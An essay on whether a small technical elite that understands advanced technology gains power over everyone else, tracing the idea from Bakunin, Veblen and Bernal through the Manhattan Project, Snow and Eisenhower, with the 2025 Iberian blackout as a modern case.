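# Technological change and the concentration of understanding in a small technical elite

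## What it means for only a few people to understand a technology

People have long worried that advanced technology may become so difficult that only a handful of experts understand it, and that those experts will then hold power over everyone else. Writers expressed this worry about scientists in the 1920s and about nuclear weapons after 1945, and they express it now about artificial intelligence. It often accompanies the idea of a technological singularity, a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by minds greater than human, becomes impossible for humans to predict or understand.

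The small group with the expertise to build, judge or direct an advanced technology is usually called a technical elite. Concentration of understanding means that few people know how a technology works well enough to judge claims and decisions about it. It differs from concentration of power, in which few people can decide outcomes for many without effective checks. Most of the dispute is about whether the first leads to the second. People easily confuse the two in ordinary speech, moving from "they understand it" to "they control it".

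### Understanding, access and control

Here, understanding a system means being able to explain it and judge claims about it. Having access means being able to use it, and having control means being able to decide what is done with it.

A power grid shows fairly clearly how access, understanding and control differ. On an ordinary day almost everyone in Spain has access to the grid, but few could explain what keeps the voltage steady, and fewer still have any say in which power stations run. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal went down. An electrical engineer stuck in a lift that afternoon still understood the grid but had no access to electricity. Government buildings also lost power, according to the BBC's *Spain's government blames huge blackout on grid regulator and private firms* (2025), but the government kept its legal authority over the grid. People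 can therefore understand or control a technology without having access to it.

People can also control a technology without understanding it well enough. Red Eléctrica, the partly state-owned company that operates Spain's transmission grid, decides how much generation must be kept ready. The minister responsible, Sara Aagesen, said the company should have switched on another thermal plant that day but had calculated that it was unnecessary. The company disputes this. Whoever is right, the people with the power to decide did not foresee what the grid was about to do.

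The fullest explanation came almost eleven months after the blackout, from a panel of 49 experts who had little or no part in running Spain's power system. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up the panel, which met sixteen times and published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to a combination of problems rather than a single fault. Oscillations, gaps in voltage control and sudden drops in output together pushed the voltage up quickly. Generators disconnected, and the disconnections cascaded until the whole system lost power. Nobody had seen a blackout of this kind in continental Europe before. By the time the report came out, the panel probably understood the blackout better than anyone else, but it could only make recommendations.

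### Three things "beyond understanding" can mean

People who call a technology "beyond understanding" may mean that only a few experts understand the whole of it. They may mean that many experts each understand a part but nobody understands the whole. Or they may mean that no human understands it at all.

Clear examples of technologies that only a few people understand as a whole are mostly small. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) describes a gas laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure when everyone else was stuck below about half of that. It fitted on a laboratory bench, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. A Canadian defence laboratory had it running early in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. Until 1970, presumably only the people in that laboratory and a few others with the right clearance could have explained it.

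It is much more common for understanding to be scattered among many people. In *I, Pencil*, a famous essay in defence of free markets, Read (1958) claimed that no single person knows how to make an ordinary pencil. Loggers know timber, graphite miners know graphite, someone else knows lacquer, and the president of the pencil company likewise knows only his own small part. Read thought it wonderful that pencils get made without a mastermind directing the work.

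The banking system before 2008 had the same structure and a worse ending. When Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming, Besley and Hennessy (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, replied on behalf of a British Academy forum. One large bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers. Each calculated the risk in some slice of the business, often with very good mathematics, and by the usual standards many people were doing their jobs well. What they missed was how the slices added up, and no single authority had jurisdiction over the sum. (Many people had warned of trouble in general terms. Nobody had foreseen its exact form and timing.)

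Scattered understanding worked for pencils and failed for banks, plausibly because a bad pencil shows up at the end of the production line, whereas the risks in the banking system built up between institutions, where it was nobody's job to look. If so, scattered understanding is dangerous mainly when the faults are in the system as a whole and stay hidden until late. The Iberian grid looks like another case, except that a panel was later able to work out what had happened.

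The technological singularity belongs with the case in which no human understands the technology. When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the term into use in 1983, he wrote that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding", meaning the understanding of all humans. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) collects the best-known definitions, several of which concern the speed of change more than comprehension. None of the passages it quotes describes a minority of experts who still understand what is happening when everyone else no longer does.

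The usual definitions of the singularity and the worry about a technical elite concern different situations that to some extent exclude each other. If nobody understands a machine, its builders can't rule through a superior understanding of it. They might still own it, have sole access to it, or control its off switch, any of which could make them very powerful. That power would come from access or control, so teaching the public more about the machine would do little to reduce it.

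Outsiders have trouble telling these situations apart, because someone who cannot follow an expert's reasoning will also struggle to notice when it is missing. Besley and Hennessy wrote that before 2008 most people were convinced that the banks knew what they were doing and that clever financiers had found new ways of managing risk. Nobody understood the whole system, but the public believed that a few people did.

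### Why people rely on experts they cannot check

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, or that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. The list raises the question of whether such beliefs are irrational.

Hardwig described an expert, A, a layperson, B, and some claim, *p*. A has done the research and has evidence for *p*. B has no such evidence, but has good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe *p*. B's reasons are all about A, for example that A has spent years on the question or that other people in the field take A seriously. They add nothing to the case for *p* itself. Hardwig argued that B's belief in *p* is still rational, even if B could never have done the research, cannot weigh the results and does not understand them.

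In any complex culture, far more evidence bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. Hardwig argued that if B is irrational, then nearly everyone is irrational about nearly everything, and people become less rational as their culture learns more. He reasonably rejected that conclusion as absurd.

B may be able to avoid relying on one or a few experts by studying their subjects, but if he tried this with every expert, he would end up with many crude and untested opinions. If B asks C for a second opinion, he has to trust C's judgement of A, which only makes the chain of trust longer. Hardwig concluded that a layperson can raise an objection, but only A and A's colleagues can judge whether it is any good. B may therefore have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to him.

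Experts are in the same position towards one another. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists had spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched about two and a half million pictures to find and measure 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. None of them could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might call for, because they were all experimentalists. Hardwig suggested that in such cases it may be better to say "we know" than "I know". A technical elite in a field like this has its expertise only as long as its members work together, because each of them is a layperson about most of what the group knows.

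Hardwig did allow that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He noticed that such suspicions count for more coming from a layperson than from a fellow expert. A colleague can ignore the expert's motives and test the argument, but a layperson cannot test it and so has to rely largely on judging those motives. Where the best experts disagree, Hardwig thought that laypeople should suspend belief or admit that whatever view they settle on has no rational basis.

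### When dependence becomes a political problem

Hardwig ended by saying that his conclusions threatened equality and democracy, but left that for another occasion. Depending on experts does not by itself create this threat. Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, point out that patients rely on their doctors' diagnoses and ministers on their advisers. A minister does not lose power to her advisers merely because they know things she does not, because she can ignore or replace them.

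Having only a few people understand a technology becomes a political problem if those experts want something different from what the public wants, or if nobody can remove them. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker holds that accepting an expert's judgement over one's own is rationally mandatory, but only if one has good grounds to trust the expert. *Living with Ignorance*, which quotes her, considers the case where one side knows much more than the other and their incentives do not align. In that case, the layperson loses those grounds for trust and has nothing to replace them.

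The power to remove those in charge matters because people need little technical knowledge to use it. A voter who doesn't know what reactive power is can still tell when the lights go out. If the public can dismiss those in charge when things go badly, it keeps some control without understanding the technology. Without that power, it depends on the experts remaining both competent and well-meaning, and has no remedy if they stop being either.

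Honest, removable experts can still do terrible damage, as in the 2008 financial crisis, but that seems a different kind of failure. In Besley and Hennessy's account, the financiers mostly deceived themselves along with everyone else, though their large bonuses gave them no encouragement to look harder. The harm came from ignorance, and nobody had used superior knowledge to impose their will on the public.

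The dispute over the Iberian blackout shows how hard it can be to separate technical explanations from the interests of those who give them. The government published a 182-page report that redacted the names of companies and power stations. The report blamed both the grid operator and plant operators, but it did not explain what had set off the voltage surges, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). The state partly owns the grid operator, whose president was a former Socialist minister. Reuters' *Spain's grid operator disputes miscalculation in blackout report* (2025) reports that the operator's parent company, Redeia, rejected the finding that it had miscalculated and pointed to power plants that had disconnected while the voltage was still within legal limits. The electricity companies then hired their own experts, who blamed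 the operator. According to SweetCrudeReports' *Spanish power utilities blame grid operator for April blackout* (2025), those experts had not examined whether conventional plants had regulated voltage as required, and they lacked some of the data on the disconnections because it was confidential. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) shows that the companies were still blaming the operator a year later.

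A Spanish voter following all this had good reason to take Hardwig's advice and suspend belief, but she did have institutions that made experts with different employers check each other's work. An Austrian and a Hungarian from grid operators that the blackout had not directly affected led the European panel, and 30 of its 49 members came from regulators. Red Eléctrica also had a seat. Spain's own regulator, the CNMC, later inspected nine hydroelectric stations. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the CNMC judged the recovery swift and effective, but found that nobody had ever fully tested the procedure for restarting the grid and that some stations in the contingency plans were unavailable when needed. Ordinary people still could not check the engineering themselves, but they no longer had to take the word of whoever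 was most likely to be blamed.

### Tacit knowledge

A threat to dismiss experts is only useful if someone else can do their job, and documents alone often can't teach someone how. Tacit knowledge is know-how gained by practice that written instructions don't fully convey. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. The Canadian laser is one of the best examples of it.

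After the laboratory announced the laser, journals published good information on how to build one. But in an interview in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that everybody who worked from the articles alone failed. They built something that looked like a laser but did not lase. A large, heavy capacitor had to feed a very fast pulse of current to the top electrode, and anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench. That made the connecting lead too long, and its inductance (its resistance to a rapid change in current) too high. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser had seen the capacitor held up near the top electrode in a metal frame, and they built a frame too.

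Collins thought that all knowledge is partly tacit, even algebra. Teachers explain the rules for solving an equation, but nobody teaches that an *x* in chalk means the same as an *x* in ink. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) studied Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat the measurements, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

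Understanding can therefore stay concentrated after secrecy ends. A country that dismisses the people who have it may be unable to replace them with files alone, a problem that also arises in nuclear weapons design. But the advantage of having such people shrinks over time. Anyone who had built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days, and knowledge spread between laboratories as people visited. By 1974 two or three companies were selling the lasers ready-made to customers who did not need to know about the wire.

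## Scientists as a future ruling class, before 1945

The fear that a learned few will rule everyone else is much older than computers. Harold Innis, a Canadian economic historian writing around 1950, found this pattern in the ancient world and called it a monopoly of knowledge. Egyptian writing was so complicated that it took a long apprenticeship to learn, and the priests and scribes who learned it became a powerful class. Other Egyptians couldn't read, so they had to trust a scribe's account of what a document contained.

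Monopolies like this can break. In Europe, the clergy lost their hold on the written word as printing made books cheap and schools eventually taught most people to read. But Innis worried about the mass newspapers and broadcasting networks of his own day. Almost everyone could read by then, but very few people owned the outlets that reached millions and controlled what they published.

### Scholars who keep secrets and scholars who govern

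In *New Atlantis* (1627), Bacon imagined an island whose scholars deliberately keep a monopoly of knowledge. The fellows of its research college, Solomon's House, meet to decide which of their inventions to publish, and they swear an oath to conceal the others. They tell the state some of these secrets and withhold the rest.

Bacon, a former Lord Chancellor of England, seems to have found nothing sinister in this. His chaplain, William Rawley, explained in a preface that Bacon had also thought of writing laws for the island, but had finished only his description of the college. He therefore never had to say what the government could do about a college that hid things from it.

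The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin took up roughly that question two and a half centuries later, in *What is Authority* (1870). He imagined a society governed by an academy of the most illustrious scientists, motivated only by love of truth, and thought the result would still be monstrous. He argued that science is always incomplete, so laws based on its latest findings would force people to live in ways that didn't suit them. People who obeyed such laws out of reverence for a science they didn't understand would sink to the level of animals. Power would also corrupt the academy, which would soon abandon science and try to stay in office by making the public ever more stupid, and so more in need of direction.

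The point about corruption is probably the most important for the later history of the worry, because it implies that experts who hold power have a motive to widen the gap in understanding, even if the gap began as an accident of who had the training.

Bakunin had no objection to experts as such. He asked a cobbler about boots and an engineer about railways, compared several experts' opinions when he could, and made up his own mind. Hardwig's argument about laypeople suggests this is harder than it sounds, since someone who compares two engineers' opinions often can't tell which is right. But Bakunin was still free to reject their advice, and he valued that freedom more than reaching the correct answer.

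In 1872, during his quarrel with Karl Marx over the international workers' movement, Bakunin warned that a socialist state would need immense knowledge to run a whole country's farms, factories, banks and trade. He thought it would therefore create a new class of "real and counterfeit scientists and scholars" to rule over an ignorant majority. He was shrewd to include the counterfeit ones, because people with only a reputation for knowledge can rule a majority that can't tell the difference.

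Bakunin is difficult to use as a prophet of technical elites for two reasons. He thought that elected parliaments turned into oligarchies in much the same way, so his argument counts against nearly every government, and a reader who accepts parliaments needs another reason to fear scientists more. He also expected the learned government to need a large army because the masses would hate it, so even in his account experts gain office through knowledge but need force to keep it.

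### Engineers who understood industry and did not control it

The American economist Thorstein Veblen thought that the people who understood modern industry had very little say over it. *The Engineers and the Price System* (Veblen, 1921) described steel, coal, oil, electricity and transport as one interlocking mechanism. In Veblen's account, early factory owners could usually follow what went on inside their works. As the processes grew more specialised, owners and bankers concentrated on finance and understood less and less of the work. They came to depend on technicians whom they neither understood nor trusted.

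The owners nevertheless decided how much to produce, and according to Veblen they kept output low to keep prices up. He wrote that engineers with a free hand could raise production to somewhere between three and twelve times its current level, and called this an open secret. (He did not show how anyone had arrived at the figures.)

The engineers put up with it because they were employees, whom the owners could hire and fire, and because they worked separately and had never conferred as a group. Veblen thought that this was almost the only thing holding them back. He believed that a strike by a tiny fraction of one per cent of the population would stop industry, and that afterwards a "soviet of technicians", a council of engineers advised by some economists, could run the economy for the general benefit.

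In the book's last chapter, Veblen told his readers that they had no reason to fear or hope for a revolution, though people have often taken the book as a forecast of one. He wrote that the engineers were loyal to their employers, and that Americans revered businessmen and regarded technicians as over-specialised cranks, an opinion that many technicians more or less shared. He thought the engineers could shut the country down by themselves within weeks, but to restart it under their own management they would need at least the tolerance of the public and the active support of the workers in transport and the main industries. Without those, they would achieve only a period of hardship.

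In Veblen's account, engineers had nearly all the understanding and could have wrecked the economy, but they still took orders from people who didn't know how a blast furnace worked. They did so because they lacked organisation and public consent. His account counts against the belief that superior understanding leads to power by itself. In the 1930s a North American technocracy movement, which drew on Veblen's ideas, campaigned for engineers to take over the economy. "Technocracy" means government by technical experts, or the view that experts should govern. The movement attracted much attention during the Depression but never came close to governing.

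### A machine that nobody understands as a whole

Veblen assumed that the engineers collectively understood the industrial system. E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) imagines what might happen if they no longer did. People live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. Its designers, long dead, left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion of them, and the better someone knows his own part, the less he knows about his neighbour's.

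The first sign of trouble is a fault in the music. People complain to the committee responsible for repairs, are told that someone will see to it, and get used to the noise. Then the bathwater begins to smell. Eventually the repair system needs repairing, and nobody knows how to do it. When the Machine stops, the people who depend on it die.

The story has a central committee, but it mostly announces changes that would have come anyway. No small group gains power by understanding the Machine, because no small group understands it. Forster's world is therefore much more like the banks before 2008 than like Bakunin's academy. Rule by experts and dependence on a system nobody understands call for different remedies. Dismissing the committee would have been a sensible defence against tyrants, but it would not have kept the air supply working.

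### Haldane's lonely biologist and Russell's rulers

In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge society. The published version, *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924), includes a history of the next 150 years as a rather stupid undergraduate might one day write it. In it, two scientists produce the first child grown outside the womb in 1951. By the time the undergraduate writes his essay, fewer than 30 per cent of British children are born from the womb, and each new generation descends from a small, carefully selected minority.

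The scientists who bring all this about do not govern. Haldane's typical biologist is a scrubby, underpaid man who quarrels about flatworms. Capitalists protect him because his work is profitable. His discoveries may destroy religions and empires, but other people choose how to use them. Haldane pictured voters three hundred years later choosing between candidates who promised more musicians and candidates who promised more girls, though he thought elections might well have disappeared by then. He called science "the answer of the few to the demands of the many", who wanted to be rich, live comfortably and win their wars. On this view, most people don't understand science but still decide what to ask of it, often without knowing what they will get.

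The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) doubted that most people would decide anything. In *Icarus, or the Future of Science*, he wrote that long experience of statesmen made him fear that science would serve "the power of dominant groups". His argument was much more about communications than expertise. Before the telegraph, an ambassador or provincial governor had to settle most questions himself because he couldn't wait for orders. Afterwards, the capital could send instructions at once, and could send troops by rail if he disobeyed. Large newspapers and state schools similarly centralised control of opinion.

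Russell thought that as organisations grew, their members lost control of them even where they kept a vote. His example was a railway company, whose shareholders own it but have no practical way to organise an opposition, so the directors do much as they please. In the same way, a country might become formally more democratic while its people had less and less control. He expected governments to follow the wishes of whoever controlled armaments and raw materials. Such people don't need to understand chemistry themselves, because they can employ chemists.

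Physiologists were learning that glands affect temperament, and Russell also imagined a state that used injections to give the children of its rulers a disposition to command and the children of workers a disposition to obey. He did not think putting scientists in charge would help. "Technical scientific knowledge does not make men sensible in their aims," he wrote. He expected ordinary officials to run any selective breeding programme, and to breed from prime ministers and bishops, although the scientists who recommended such programmes liked to imagine that people like themselves would run them.

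He also did not propose to spread the knowledge more widely. The only solid hope he saw was for one power, perhaps the United States, to dominate the world and grow milder once it felt secure. He then wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

### Bernal's argument that scientists would separate from everyone else

J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and Marxist, was 27 when he published the fullest early account of scientists as a future ruling class, in the same series of short books as Haldane's and Russell's. The book proposes that people move into floating spherical settlements in space and gradually replace their organs with machinery. McCray reports in *Worldly Devils* that the London *Daily Herald* covered it in February 1929 under the headline "NO MORE SEX!" According to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, science-fiction writers took ideas from it for decades.

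The last chapter of Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* is about who would go and who would stay. Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening. He began with a time when peace and good planning had met everyone's bodily needs. People might then settle down to enjoy themselves forever, or some might find a new purpose and live for thinking. He doubted that everyone would make this change, noting that most fish stayed in the sea when some moved onto land.

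History seemed to suggest that a division would not last. Classes and cultures had repeatedly risen so far above others that the gap looked permanent, but each time it had closed. Bernal thought this was because aristocrats differed from other people only superficially and weren't advancing in a way that increased their lead. Either they fell, or their advantages spread until everybody had them. He saw the same thing happening in his own day, as eastern countries rapidly copied the West.

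He thought scientists might be an exception, because they did keep advancing. For centuries they had been few and had worked alone or in small groups. Industry had increased their numbers and brought them together, and America, China and Russia were beginning to accept that experts should run things.

Bernal expected that scientists would not need to seize power. Scientific bodies would begin as advisers and probably remain so in name, but as psychology improved, power would depend more on advice and less on force, and real sovereignty would move to the advisers. (President Eisenhower warned Americans about a similar shift in 1961.) The scientists would keep the world supplied with food and comfort while continuing their research. Everyone else would have the arts, religion and good health, and might be glad to leave the machinery to the scientists, who would know enough psychology and physiology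 to keep the public perfectly docile while letting it feel free.

Bernal knew that this was more or less what Russell feared. He replied that the existing rulers could not make it last. They would grow steadily less efficient while the clever people they had shut out grew more effective, and there would be a revolution. Only a government of scientists could keep such a system going, and only while it kept increasing its power over nature. If it ever stopped, it would decline into pedantry and become "a perfectly ordinary aristocracy". Bakunin had predicted much the same decline, but he thought it would soon happen to every scientific government.

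Bernal thought that once some people had begun to alter their bodies and live in space, there would also be a real physical barrier between them and the rest. He estimated that the departing group, "a class of technicians and experts", would be perhaps ten per cent of the world's population. He thought a split would cause less trouble than an attempt to change everybody. Most people, given peace and plenty, might not mind what a few useful fanatics did to themselves, and if they eventually realised that something terrible had happened, it would be too late to do anything about it.

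Bernal's future matches the worry about a technical elite much better than the usual definitions of the singularity do. In it, a minority of humans still understand what is going on when the majority no longer can, and it doesn't require thinking machines like those Vinge later described.

### Why Bernal thought the obstacles would weaken

Bernal raised serious objections to his own forecast. Experiments were growing more complicated, and laboratories were coming to resemble factories, with more and more routine workers from outside science. Research also needed a growing supply of first-class minds. Nobody could tell which infants would turn out to be geniuses, so science had to educate widely and recruit from every class. This constant intake of outsiders would make it hard for scientists to become a separate species.

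He thought the scientists' own feelings were an even stronger obstacle. Apart from their work, they were like their neighbours. They believed they were serving humanity even when they were inventing depth charges, and the suggestion that they were about to abandon most of mankind would have shocked them more than anyone else.

He argued that these obstacles would weaken over time. Science was becoming so important that scientists would get large funds of their own and no longer have to beg for money. Their corporations might turn into something like independent states and carry out their biggest experiments without consulting the outside world, which would be "less and less able to judge what the experiments were about". He doubted that a capitalist country would let them grow so rich, but he thought that in a future Soviet state, safe from attack, scientific institutions would gradually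 become the government. Scientists would start to identify with the progress of science instead of with their class or nation, and an education that put scientific values above moral and political ones would make everyone else less inclined to resist.

Bernal's discussion suggests that wide recruitment would be needed only until someone learned to recognise a future genius in the cradle, or to produce one from any child by the right schooling. That is an answer, although it depends on a discovery that nobody had made. He has no real answer on outside labour. Workers on whom a laboratory depends can stop it, much as Veblen's engineers could stop a steelworks. Bernal wrote that projects like his would multiply the need for outside labour many times over, but a page or so later he counted it among the obstacles that would fade.

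Bernal calmly described several possible outcomes if the obstacles did fade. The better-organised group might have to reduce the others' numbers in self-defence until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. Or the scientists might move to space and leave the Earth to the old mankind, perhaps as "a human zoo" so well managed that its inhabitants would not know they were being observed.

### How much of the argument depends on knowledge

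Bernal treated several advantages as one, although different people could hold them. The step in his argument where scientists go from advising rulers to ruling depends on knowledge more than the other steps do. Even that step requires rulers who choose to defer to their advisers, or a public that psychologists have learned to manage, and a ruler can hire psychologists. Bernal's reply to Russell assumed that the old rulers would shut clever people out and so provoke them to revolt. Those rulers might instead employ and protect clever people, as capitalists already did in Haldane's account.

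The scientific corporations need money and permission to be independent. Bernal all but admitted this when he wrote that capitalist states would probably refuse to let them become so powerful. Altered bodies and distance are what would make the split permanent. Knowledge alone would not be enough, because it can spread, and he had just explained that earlier elites lost their lead that way.

The remaining factor is the public's growing inability to judge the experiments. This is concentration of understanding in the strict sense, and it leaves the public without warning. Understanding alone would not let people stop the scientists, because they would also need some hold over the money or the laboratories. A public that controlled the budget could call a halt even if it understood very little, but it would have trouble knowing when to, and in Bernal's story people find out after the moment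 has passed. Ignorance therefore makes it much easier for the scientists to accumulate power unopposed, but it isn't the source of that power.

The ten per cent would not understand everything either. Bernal named specialisation as one of the chief threats to science, since each specialist knows little of other fields. He proposed giving every researcher simplified knowledge from other subjects. He also foresaw planned research that would occupy hundreds of workers for many years, with organisers turning the "incoherent ideas of the thinkers" into plans of action. The organisers might well gain more power than the thinkers, even though they understood less of the science.

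Events in the Soviet Union soon went against the forecast. In 1930 the government tried leading engineers on charges of plotting against the state. In 1940 it arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most distinguished geneticist, who died in prison. These events don't strictly refute Bernal, who had said that he did not mean the Soviet state of his own day, but they show how little expert knowledge protects people from someone who commands the police.

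Bernal partly welcomed what Russell feared. He wrote that the final arrangement ought to please both sides, since the scientists would have their research and everyone else would have a good life on Earth. But he admitted that imagining the bodily changes had disgusted him too, and that his opponents might be as right as he was. Russell objected that scientific knowledge gives nobody better aims, and Bernal never claimed that it did. He thought scientists' curiosity might prove stronger than their humanity.

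## Nuclear weapons and decisions taken by the few, 1945 to 1995

Bernal expected scientists to gain power as their projects grew too large and obscure for outsiders to judge. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, was the first on anything like that scale, employing about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Outsiders could not judge it because they did not know it existed, and most of the people working on it did not know its purpose.

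### Workers who did not know what they were making

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, held that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". In Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women just out of high school sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles within a set range. They were separating uranium, but their supervisors told them only what a good reading looked like. Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's senior officers, later recalled a contest in which these operators outproduced a team of physicists on the same machines, because the physicists kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved.

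Groves allowed an exception at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists working on connected problems talk to one another, and he held regular meetings open to the scientific staff. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet intelligence had known about the West's research since September 1941, according to the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Harry Truman did not get a full briefing until 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

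The scientists who understood the bomb did not decide how to use it. In July 1945 seventy scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering public terms of surrender. The petition went through official channels and never reached him. Four leading physicists on an advisory panel, including Oppenheimer, saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb, but added that they had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" it raised. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman's generals put in writing that nobody was to drop another bomb without his express authority. Truman could not have explained in any detail how the weapon worked, but this did not weaken his authority over it.

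### Knowledge that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the category "restricted data", which covers almost everything about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever works it out. Lawyers call such information "born classified". On this reading of the law, a physicist who designs a weapon from library books has produced a state secret that she may not share.

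The government itself had already published a good deal. In August 1945 it released the physicist Henry Smyth's history of the project, which explained the basic principles of fission and how factories had produced the fissile material. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that officials wanted partly to encourage an informed public debate and partly to head off lurid speculation.

Secrecy also limited who could take part in decisions. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials had to decide whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Commission's advisory committee, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it. The public learned of the debate largely because a senator inadvertently revealed it on television that November. Truman approved the work in January 1950. According to *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden,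 2007), Truman asked scientists no questions and listened only to people who were eager to build the weapon. I. I. Rabi, a physicist on the committee, said he never forgave Truman.

Rigden's account is only partly fair in suggesting that a politician ignored the experts. Some of the people eager to build the hydrogen bomb were themselves distinguished physicists, such as Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. The committee's objections were also partly moral, since most of its members feared that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. A president who had spent a week with the committee would have understood the physics better, but would still have had to choose between experts who disagreed on a question that physics could not settle.

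The law excluded people from meetings more effectively than it stopped ideas from being published. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it eventually failed. MacKenzie writes that the attempt backfired, because it drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses. It also made collecting such information a civil-liberties cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves at Los Alamos, where someone had declassified it by mistake.

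### Snow on choices made in secret

C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a physicist and recruited scientists for the wartime government, gave the best-known account of such decisions in lectures at Harvard in 1960, published the next year as *Science and Government*. It struck him as bizarre that in advanced societies "the cardinal choices have to be made by a handful of men", in secret, and that the men with the legal power to choose could not have first-hand knowledge of what the choices depended on. He had the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles in mind, but his main story was about two British scientists who had once been friends.

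Henry Tizard, a chemist, chaired a small secret committee on air defence from 1935. The committee backed radar when it was little more than a promising idea. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and close friend of Winston Churchill, joined the committee and quarrelled with it. According to Snow, he wanted higher priority for other schemes, such as detecting aircraft by their heat and dropping bombs on parachutes in front of them. Two members resigned in protest, and the minister re-formed the committee without Lindemann. Britain had a working chain of radar stations by the time the German air force attacked in 1940.

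By then Churchill was prime minister, and Lindemann had become his scientific adviser. In March 1942 Lindemann calculated that bombers could destroy about half the houses in Germany's larger towns within eighteen months. Tizard thought the figure for destroyed houses was five times too high. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who advised the navy, independently thought it was six times too high. The government sided with Lindemann, and people around Whitehall called Tizard a defeatist. Snow wrote that a postwar survey found the estimate was ten times too high.

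The ministers had conflicting figures from two eminent scientists and, like Hardwig's layperson, no good way of telling whose were right. Snow thought that Lindemann won because he had Churchill's trust, and called this "court politics". He concluded that no government should give one scientist so much influence, especially one whose rivals can't answer him in public. He also thought that secrecy went to people's heads. He wanted scientists at every level of government, so that no adviser would be the only one who understood the subject.

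Lindemann's defenders, including his former student R. V. Jones, replied that he had supported radar and that Snow had made him the villain in a disagreement about priorities. They had a point. The bombing story is also weaker than it looks, because the Air Ministry had ordered attacks on German cities in February 1942, six weeks before Lindemann's paper, so he was supplying arguments for an existing policy. Tizard had also won the earlier dispute by methods much like those that later defeated him, when he sat on a secret committee and a sympathetic minister removed his opponent. Closed politics gave Britain radar and later a badly wrong estimate, and an outsider could not have known at the time which advice was sound.

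Bernal imagined rule by those who understood, while Snow worried about choices made by politicians who did not understand and who depended on whichever expert they listened to. Such an adviser can have great influence, but he loses it as soon as his patron loses office or grows impatient with him.

### Eisenhower's two warnings

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave a televised speech to the country on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office. The official text, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Eisenhower, Dwight D* folder, contains two separate warnings, though people mostly remember the speech for one phrase.

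Eisenhower's first warning was about arms. He said the United States had had no permanent arms industry until recently. Now three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and the country spent more on military security each year than the net income of all its corporations. He thought this was necessary, but he asked Americans to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex".

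Eisenhower then turned to research, which had become so expensive that the government was paying for more and more of it. He warned that federal money could dominate the nation's scholars, and of the opposite danger that public policy "could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He mentioned this elite in one sentence and did not say who belonged to it.

Malcolm Moos, a political scientist and Eisenhower's chief speechwriter, and Ralph Williams, a naval officer, drafted most of the president's farewell address. In *Eisenhower's farewell addresses*, Hess, the third member of the speechwriting team, also credits "massive additions and corrections" from the president's brother Milton. A memo by Williams from October 1960 complained about generals who retired early and took jobs in the arms industry. Moos had been reading aerospace journals that a naval aide left in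 his office, and was astonished by the number of advertisements from defence companies. *Eisenhower and the Farewell Address* (2024), a chapter published by Cornell University Press, reports that Moos added the words "whether sought or unsought" to avoid suggesting that anyone was deliberately subverting American liberties.

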